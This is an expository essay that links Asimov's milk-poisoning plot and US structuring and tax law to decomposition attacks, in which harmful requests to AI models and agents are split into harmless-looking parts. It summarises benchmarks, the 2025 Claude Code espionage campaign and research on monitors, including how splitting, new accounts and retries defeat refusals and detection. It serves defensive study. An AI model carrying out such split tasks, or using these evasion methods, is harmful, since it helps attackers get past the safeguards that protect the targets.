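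A planner can poison the food before anyone seals it, or he can attack some other way. Baley guards his meals, but the attack on him in chapter 12 comes by arrow. Food has to pass through one place where somebody can check it, but there is no such place for arrows or for the robot arm that Gladia used on her husband.

### Who gave the order

The robots could also record who gave each order. This would help an investigator after a crime and let robots notice when one person had ordered two suspicious tasks. But the record would contain everything every Solarian had asked for, and its keeper could misuse it. The robots would also have to identify people reliably. Baley's robot driver lowered the car roof when a voice told it to over a line that Daneel had opened, and nothing suggests that it checked whose voice it was.

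Even a perfect record might not reveal the murder in Baley's example, because the planner never orders a robot to serve the milk. The record would show one man doing an experiment and another having his usual drink. To link the two steps, the robots would have to recognize that both involved the same glass.

These remedies work better in combination, but not as well as multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If three remedies each miss one plan in ten and fail independently, only one plan in a thousand gets past all three. But a planner who passes off poison as vanilla can defeat the questions, the announcements and the record with the same lie. Adding a chemical test of the drink helps more than adding another remedy of that kind, because the test doesn't depend on what the planner said.

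### Splitting cash to avoid a report

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, the duty the Bank of New England neglected. A customer who doesn't want a report can make several smaller transactions, preferably at different banks. Each teller then sees a lawful transaction under the limit and unknowingly helps the customer avoid the report.

In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split up transactions to avoid a report, which lawyers call structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who does this "for the purpose of evading" a report, and that purpose links the transactions. Someone who splits $12,000 into two equal deposits to avoid a report commits a crime, while someone who earns $6,000 twice in a week and deposits it each time does not.

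In the leading case, *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court recounts that Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino in October 1988 and had a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash, and the casino told him it would have to report the payment. It then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him around the local banks. He knew the banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought a cashier's check for less than $10,000 at each one.

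Ratzlaf clearly meant to avoid the reports, but he said he hadn't known that splitting the money was illegal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, appeals courts had all held that this didn't matter until one disagreed in 1993. The Supreme Court sided with Ratzlaf, five to four. The law at the time punished only people who violated it "willfully", and the majority read this to mean that the splitter had to know he was breaking the law.

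Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, pointed out that people split cash for reasons that aren't especially wicked. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she thinks reports lead to tax audits, and someone else might want to hide his wealth from a former spouse. Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that ignorance of the law is not normally an excuse.

Congress soon overruled the decision by deleting the word "willful" from the structuring law, as Williams describes in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*. Prosecutors must still prove that the splitter knew about the reports and meant to avoid them, but not that he knew splitting was a crime. Ginsburg's shopkeeper could therefore go to prison today for up to five years.

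### Seizures from people with lawful money

The investigators who enforce this law can see a series of deposits just under $10,000, which may be a drug dealer's or a restaurant's, but they can't observe the depositor's purpose directly. Under civil forfeiture, the government can take the money without convicting its owner. Tax Controversy 360's *Taxpayer Advocate Questions IRS CID’s Narrow Reading* explains that from 2012 to 2014 criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a policy of seizing money in structuring cases even when all of it came from legal sources.

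The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed these cases in a 2017 report whose title is its main finding, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*. The ABA Banking Journal (2017) gives the figures for a sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2015. In 231 of them, or 83%, the money came from a legal source and TIGTA identified no tax violation. Another 7.5% involved legal money and a tax violation, and 9.4% involved illegal activity or illegal sources.

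The owners in those 231 cases forfeited $17.3 million, an average of about $75,000 each. Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals* adds that 210 of the 252 legal-source cases affected businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations. These businesses can have a good reason to keep their deposits small. An owner whose insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash, for instance, will want to go to the bank before the till holds that much. This isn't structuring, because the owner isn't trying to avoid a report, but the bank statements look the same. TIGTA also found 21 cases in which investigators had compromised people's rights, according to Tax Controversy 360.

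Over the whole period, the government forfeited $130.6 million in 649 investigations, and the ABA Banking Journal infers that a massive part of this was lawful money. If 83% of all 649 cases resembled the legal-source cases in the sample, the lawful money would come to about $40 million. Taking 83% of the total, or about $108 million, would be a mistake because the legal-source cases in the sample were much smaller than the average case.

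The 83% is also not exactly the rate at which investigators punished people who had broken no law. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that Richard Weber, who headed the IRS's criminal investigators, told TIGTA that the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources. He was right, and some of the owners probably did mean to avoid reports. But a major goal of the reports is to trace criminal money, and about nine in ten of the investigations in the sample found none.

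The IRS changed its policy in October 2014. Its commissioner, John Koskinen, told lawmakers that it would stop seizing legal money for structuring alone unless there were "exceptional circumstances" and a senior official approved, as JD Supra reports. TIGTA still found several lapses after the change. In April 2017, members of both parties reintroduced the RESPECT Act, a bill to limit these seizures, according to Money Laundering News (2017). Congress adopted such a limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime. Owners can still be prosecuted for structuring lawful money.

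### Steps that tax courts treat as one

Taxpayers also divide transactions, because several small steps can attract less tax than one large one. Under the step transaction doctrine, a court can treat formally separate steps as a single transaction for tax purposes. The Tax Adviser, an accountants' magazine, quotes a Tax Court example in which someone wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only because the direct route would have different tax consequences. The court can ignore those stops. In a 1989 decision quoted by API Exchange, the Supreme Court described the doctrine as linking the steps "rather than looking at each step in isolation".

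Tax Notes covers a dispute over the grocery company Super Market Developers and its subsidiary Weston. On paper, an outside buyer acquired Weston in 1980 and immediately sold nearly all of its assets back to Super Market Developers. Super Market Developers received $2,353,258 less in the deal than it had paid for its Weston stock, and it claimed the difference as a loss. The tax code would have allowed no loss if the company had closed Weston and taken over the assets. The sale and buyback were intermediate steps between owning Weston and owning its assets directly. The IRS treated the whole deal as a liquidation and refused the loss, and a federal court in Kansas agreed.

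Courts have three tests for deciding whether to join steps, and they give different answers in the milk case:

| Test | A court joins the steps if | Milk case |
|---|---|---|
| End result | The person intended from the start to reach a particular result by means of all the steps | Joined, because the planner wanted the drinker to die |
| Interdependence | One step would have been pointless without the others | Doubtful, because an experiment and a drink each have a point of their own |
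| Binding commitment | The person was already committed to the later steps when he took the first | Separate, because nobody had promised to serve the milk |

The grocery deal fits the interdependence test well because the company had little reason, other than claiming the loss, to sell a whole business and immediately buy most of it back. The binding-commitment test is the easiest to apply, but a planner can avoid it by delaying any signing. California Tax Lawyer (2002) reports that most courts consider this test far too rigid.

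The tests can also protect taxpayers. MSSU's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* summarizes a case in which landowners gave a conservation trust options to buy three parcels of land below their value, and claimed charitable deductions for the difference. The IRS wanted to treat the three sales as one and deny the deductions. The Tax Court refused because the trust depended on money from Congress, had no legal obligation to buy, and could have bought any of the parcels without the others.

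The end-result test gives the right answer in the milk case, but a robot can't use it because only the planner knows what result he wants. The interdependence test is more promising, since a robot can ask whether a step makes sense by itself without knowing anyone's intentions. The planner's cover story is meant to make each step pass this test, and it works for the liquid and the glass of milk. It fails for the order to forget, which makes sense only as part of some other plan.

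### Links, thresholds and mistakes

Tax courts can take years over these questions and have the contracts and accounts in front of them, but a serving robot has to decide quickly, so it needs a simple way to connect one step to another. For a poisoning, the glass is a better link than the person, provided the robots know that a warning about a glass also applies to anything they pour out of it. Banks link transactions by person, adding up each customer's cash transactions for the day, and Ratzlaf only had to visit different banks to get around this.

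Adding up amounts is enough to prevent some harms. Robots that keep a daily total of each patient's medicine can refuse long before the spoonfuls add up to a fatal dose. A planner who spreads the spoonfuls over three weeks gets around the daily limit, but he may fail to kill anyone, because the body gets rid of most medicines in the meantime. A limit on cash deposits lacks this protection, because someone who deposits $100,000 over several weeks hides it just as well as someone who visits ten banks in a day. Congress therefore needed a rule about purpose as well as an amount. In the milk case, there are no amounts to add up, so the robots need either a rule about the combination, such as not serving an unidentified liquid, or a guess about purpose.

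Guesses about purpose will often be wrong, and how many mistakes are acceptable depends on the consequences. Ten mistaken suspicions for every real poisoner would be acceptable if the robots only asked each suspect a question, but the IRS took people's savings with about the same ratio of mistakes. A mistake under the step transaction doctrine is usually milder, since the taxpayer loses a tax advantage and can appeal. To keep the consequences mild, Sancilio (2016) argues that the doctrine should not trigger the heavier penalties that Congress attached to a related rule against transactions without economic substance.

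The serving robot has an even less disruptive option. If it has doubts about a glass of milk, it can pour the milk away, wash the glass and refill it from a fresh bottle. It doesn't have to accuse anyone or find out what the planner wanted, and a mistaken suspicion wastes only one glass of milk.

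## Harmful requests to AI models split into harmless-looking parts

Someone who expects an AI model to refuse a harmful request can split it into parts that each look harmless, as Baley's planner did. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. A model that receives one part is in much the same position as the robot that served the milk, because neither has any information that indicates harm.

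The parallel is looser in other ways. Baley's robots carry out the whole murder, while a person using a chatbot usually collects several answers and puts them together himself. That makes the model more like Carter, the die-sinker who made a forger's tools, than like a robot carrying a poisoned glass. The planner also needed either two robots or one that would forget. A user can send every part to the same model without giving a suspicious order to forget, because a new conversation often starts with no record of the last one. But the company that runs the model can store and compare all the conversations, which nobody on Solaria does for robots.

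The parallel is closer for agents, which are models that use software as well as answer questions. An agent can change a database in one task and send a file in another. The effects of these actions then combine in the world, as the liquid and the milk did in the glass.

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov and colleagues, 2024) describes how answers that are each permissible can together leak forbidden information. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that a weak model without safeguards can pass harmless-looking subtasks to a stronger model that has them.

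### Fifty questions about biology

A decomposition attack matters only if it gets the user something he couldn't have had without the strong model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, call this gain misuse uplift. For a set of harmful tasks *T*, it is

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

Here *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the share of tasks that an attacker completes by getting around a strong model's safeguards, and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes by itself.

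Measuring this requires questions that weak models can't answer and that safety-trained models refuse. Brown's team had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from an existing test of dangerous knowledge into 4,800 candidates. Several strong models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of them, and safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. After the team removed questions that weak models could answer, 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

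A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then broke each biology question into parts, sent them to a strong model and worked out a final answer from the replies. For comparison, the team also tried several jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Asked in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
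| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting harmful questions into parts helped most with the models that refused most. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the parts. With o3-mini, which rarely refused, splitting gained only a few points.

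GPT-5 scored only 1.3% when asked directly because it refused to answer, so the rise to 50.6% exaggerates what an attacker would gain from the model. If each question had four options, guessing would score 25%, and the uplift over guessing would be about 25 percentage points. The test also had only fifty questions, and answering multiple-choice biology questions correctly takes much less ability than making a weapon.

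Splitting seems to have raised the score on harmful questions because it avoided refusals, rather than because the strong model did more work on each question. Brown and colleagues checked this with harmless questions that the model would answer directly, and splitting lowered the score on those.

### Agents with real tools

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out harmful tasks as well as answer questions about them. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The agents worked in a simulated company with databases, messaging and cloud storage. GPT-4o split each task into three to nine parts, six on average.

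Each agent received every task once as a whole and once in parts. Between parts, Kothamasu's team cleared the conversation but kept the agent's changes to the files and databases. A task counted as a success only if the result passed every check.

Six of the seven models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3) refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks and completed at most 2.8%. When the tasks came in parts, these models refused between 5.5% and 16.6% and completed between 43% and 68%. The seventh model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 24% of the whole tasks, and splitting them raised its success rate from 16% to 32%.

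A task counted as refused if the agent refused any of its parts. Assuming refusals were independent and every task had six parts, the most cautious agent refused only about 3% of parts. Three safety classifiers also flagged about 3% of the parts, so better filters for single requests would have little sign of harm to detect.

Most of the remaining failures were ordinary mistakes, such as using the software incorrectly. The more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did worse than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

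### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of a real attack of this kind. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, and attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

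The attackers' software divided the operation into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, often spending only a few minutes on an approval after Claude had worked for hours.

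The attackers also falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing their clients' defenses. Without that story, some of the jobs, such as trying out harvested passwords, would have looked suspicious. Real security testers do the same things with the owner's permission, and Claude had no evidence that the permission was missing. Like the planner's tale about an experiment on milk, the story made harmful tasks seem legitimate, and a call to the supposed client would have exposed it.

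Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several a second. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organizations and the authorities, but the attackers had already broken into some of those organizations. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and started building systems to detect attacks earlier. Claude sometimes hindered the attackers by inventing findings or reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

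### What the parts add to a web search

In some real cases, a model that supplies the harmless parts of a plan adds little, because those parts are available anyway. In January 2025, a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel after using ChatGPT. Brown and colleagues recount that one of his questions was whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. He could have found the answer with any search engine, and a model that refused such questions would mostly turn away people who meant no harm.

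Kothamasu and colleagues gave 253 harder tasks, without splitting them up, to a small Llama model modified so that it would not refuse requests. It refused none of the tasks but also completed none. An attacker with only that model would gain a great deal from a better one, even if the better model helped with only one part at a time.

But this control is weak, because an attacker can get much better models than a small Llama. Some developers publish their models' files, so anyone can run the models and try to remove the refusals. GLM-5.3, one of these models, completed more than two-fifths of the split tasks. If it could do about as well on whole tasks with its refusals removed, an attacker would have little reason to split up requests and send them to somebody else's model. Brown and colleagues found similar uplift when they replaced their small helper with stronger open models, but those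 models dated from 2025 or earlier.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, studied whether an attacker gets more useful answers when a better model answers the parts. For 600 harmful goals, they changed only the model that answered the parts, and four AI judges compared the combined answers. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the judges usually found the larger models' answers more useful to an attacker. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the parts but still did well in these comparisons, since a partial refusal can contain useful information. The judges only ranked answers against each other, so the results don't show whether any of the answers would have worked.

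Liao's team also has a theorem about this. Let *R* be the chance that a model's answers to *k* parts combine into something forbidden, and *R*\* the same chance for an ideal model that has learned everything its training data could teach it about answering such questions. If *Δ* is the model's average shortfall from the ideal on each part, measured as excess prediction error, then

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{k\Delta/2}$$

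As a model improves, *Δ* shrinks and *R* moves closer to *R*\*. If the training data doesn't contain the pieces of a dangerous plan, *R*\* is low and better models don't create the danger. This partly supports the skeptic, since the pieces must already exist somewhere. But a good model can find them and explain them clearly, which may be most of the effort needed to put together such a plan.

In practice, the bound is probably too loose to predict much. With five parts, it is useless once *Δ* reaches 0.4, because the right-hand side is then 1 and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. For real models, *Δ* probably exceeds 0.4 over a long answer, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

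### Monitors that read the whole conversation

If all the parts arrive in one conversation, a second model can read along and stop the conversation when the parts together begin to look harmful. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared such monitors on 582 harmful conversations with an agent and 583 harmless ones. They allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that saw only the current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, and one that saw everything so far caught 96%.

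Pramod's team also measured whether each monitor's first flag was well timed, meaning that it came after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had achieved the attacker's goal. The monitor that saw everything met this standard in only 17% of the harmful conversations, and the best monitor did in 50%. Nearly all of the badly timed flags were too early. The 17% slightly understates that monitor's performance, because it often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step.

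An early flag stops the attack, but it counts as a failure because a monitor that stops people during the preparations will also stop people preparing for something harmless. When the researchers inspected 21 early flags, they found that many were on steps that did no direct harm, and in one case nothing harmful had happened at all. Most monitors also flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent went on to refuse the first harmful step anyway.

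A limit of 10% would be far too high for a popular service. If 100 of a million conversations were attacks, the better monitor would catch about 96 of them and block up to 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in a thousand would be correct.

### Searching across conversations and accounts

An attacker can avoid a conversation monitor by starting a new conversation for each part. Brown and colleagues therefore kept a file of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. They scored detectors by how often they ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 50%. The file raised a large Llama model's score from 71% to 86%, but the detector still produced many false blocks when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's history.

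Someone can spread the parts of a harmful request across several accounts, and a monitor that checks each account separately may miss the connection. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that links requests from different accounts. It converts each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group collects enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic never reaches that slower step.

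They hid cyberattacks among ordinary coding and web conversations. These were exercises from security competitions, divided among many accounts:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

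Linking helps less as the harmless traffic grows, and a real service has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for each attack. An attack also counts as stopped if the monitor blocks any one of the harmful requests, though an attacker who could try that part again might still finish. Six testers spent two months attacking the monitor. Brown and colleagues used the results to improve it, but concluded that a determined attacker could still hide some of the evidence.

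Grouping requests by topic can also miss those that share a purpose but few words. A person building a robot, for example, might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Liao and colleagues trained a small search model to find earlier requests with the same purpose. A second model then judged each new request alongside five that the search had found. In the best case, this system caught 77% of the harmful requests, and 91% of the requests it flagged were harmful. If the test had contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, about 7% of the harmless ones would have been wrongly flagged.

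In a collection of 50,000 real requests, the search's top result shared the purpose of the new request 96% of the time, but this fell to 77% when Liao's team added similar-sounding requests with other purposes. A company using the method would have to store and search everyone's past conversations. Liao's team lists privacy and consent among the unsolved problems, and warns that the search could combine a user's unrelated questions into an imaginary plot.

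### Requests that nobody can link

All these monitors look for signs that separate requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a service can do when there are no such signs.

The proof compares two worlds. In both, three accounts each ask for one part of a forbidden program. In the first world, one person controls all three accounts and assembles the program. In the second, the accounts belong to three strangers who each need one part for honest work and never share their answers. Everything the service can observe, including the wording and timing of the requests, is identical. Any defense will therefore make the same decisions in both worlds, or make them with the same probabilities if it uses chance. Allowing all three requests lets the attack succeed in the first world, while blocking any of them refuses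 an honest stranger in the second.

The proof against single-action rules relied on missing memory, but this service keeps a record of everything. A more intelligent monitor wouldn't help either. It could summarize the requests, score them or study the model's draft answers, but the results would be the same in both worlds because they are computed from the same requests.

The service can still stop some attacks if it accepts false blocks. Suppose an attack has six parts, and for each part nine innocent people ask for the same thing. Blocking one part is enough to ruin the attack. But the service can't tell which of the ten requests for that part is the attacker's, so it has to block all ten, nine of them wrongly. If it does this half the time, it stops half the attacks and blocks 4.5 innocent requests on average. In general, if *D* is the smallest number of innocent requests that the service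 must block to stop every attack, and it is willing to block *B* on average, the best it can do is hold the attackers' success rate to

$$\max\{0,\ 1 - B/D\}$$

This assumes that the attacker gets one try at each part and that nothing distinguishes his requests from innocent ones. The service does better if innocent users return under familiar accounts while attackers use new ones, because it can then be strict with newcomers. On Sun's data, an ideal defender could stop every one-try attack by blocking 0.8% of the innocent requests for the same parts if the innocent users had familiar accounts, but it would have to block 17.5% if their accounts were also new.

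Retries remove most of this advantage. Suppose a service blocks each of six parts half the time, independently. With one try per part, 1.6% of attackers would get all six, but 83% would if they could try each part five times. Even with the familiar accounts, an ideal defender allowed to block 1% of the innocent requests would let through 37% of attacks if attackers had two tries per part, and 92% if they had sixteen.

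### Ten policies and 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues then tested actual defenses. They started with 500 invented programming tasks with a forbidden purpose. They kept a task if commercial models refused it as a whole, a local model without refusals couldn't do it alone, and its parts worked when the local model put them together. For 91 of these tasks, they also had at least ten innocent requests for every part, with 11,393 such requests across 365 parts. A separate collection of ordinary requests represented the rest of the traffic.

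A policy could block at most 1% of the innocent requests for the same parts and 0.5% of the ordinary ones. The ten policies included having no defense, two filters that judged one request at a time, and six defenses that used past requests, several of them adapted from earlier research. The last policy had an unfair advantage, because the researchers told it exactly which part each request would supply. These are some of the results when the attacker had one try:

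| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | False blocks, same parts | False blocks, ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Grouping similar requests across accounts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging each request with a summary of earlier ones | 97.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Matching requests to known parts and keeping count | 93.9% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Told the exact parts, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

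The summary method was the best policy within both limits, and it stopped about one attack in forty. The policy given the exact parts stopped every attack when it kept one record for all users, but it exceeded the 1% limit many times over. When it kept a separate record for each account, it failed to stop any, because the attacker used a new account for each part.

With more favorable traffic, two policies stopped nearly all one-try attacks within the limits, but a single retry raised the attackers' success rate against both to about 99%. A simple program that adapted its attacks using only whether each request got through reached a 99.4% success rate, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach.

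Grouping requests across accounts stopped no attacks here, though Brown's monitor, which had the same basic design, caught most of them. Differences in the harmless traffic probably explain much of the gap. Brown's monitor had to distinguish attacks from ordinary programming and web use, while Sun's policies also had to distinguish them from the requests of thousands of innocent people who wanted exactly what the attackers wanted. Brown's team also accepted more false blocks.

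Sun's team doesn't know how many such people a real service has, and the answer affects how discouraging the result is. If *π* is the share of innocent requests that ask for one of the sensitive parts, and *m* and *b* are the false-block rates for those requests and for all others, the overall rate is

$$\pi m + (1 - \pi)b$$

If one innocent request in a thousand asks for a sensitive part, blocking 22.3% of them means blocking only about 0.02% of all innocent requests. Many companies would accept that to prevent a serious attack. The burden would fall almost entirely on people who do honest work in the sensitive field, much as cash-reporting seizures fell on shops and restaurants. A real defense would also sometimes misjudge which requests are sensitive.

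The tests were also limited to synthetic tasks about computer security, and the researchers generated the innocent requests themselves. At first, every innocent request began with the same 162 characters, and several defenses appeared to detect attacks almost perfectly because the attack requests lacked that opening. When the researchers deleted it, those defenses did little better than chance.

### Identity and control over answers

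The proof applies only if the service can't find out who combines the answers and if attackers can easily retry under new identities. Sun and colleagues suggest changing those conditions through reliable identity checks, reputation, payment or limits on the number of requests. Even an imperfect identity check can help, because an attacker can't retry often if every new account requires a payment or a week's wait. A state-sponsored group could pay more than most attackers, and honest users would lose some of their anonymity, though Sun and colleagues mention privacy-protecting credentials.

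The service can also control what happens to the answers, for instance by running code only in a sealed environment or by giving an agent access only to the tools it needs. This works better for agents than for chatbots. In DecompBench, the parts came together in a company's own databases and files, where the company could watch for the combined result without knowing who had sent each request. A chatbot's answers leave the service as text, and the user can combine them on his own computer, where neither the model nor its maker can check the result.
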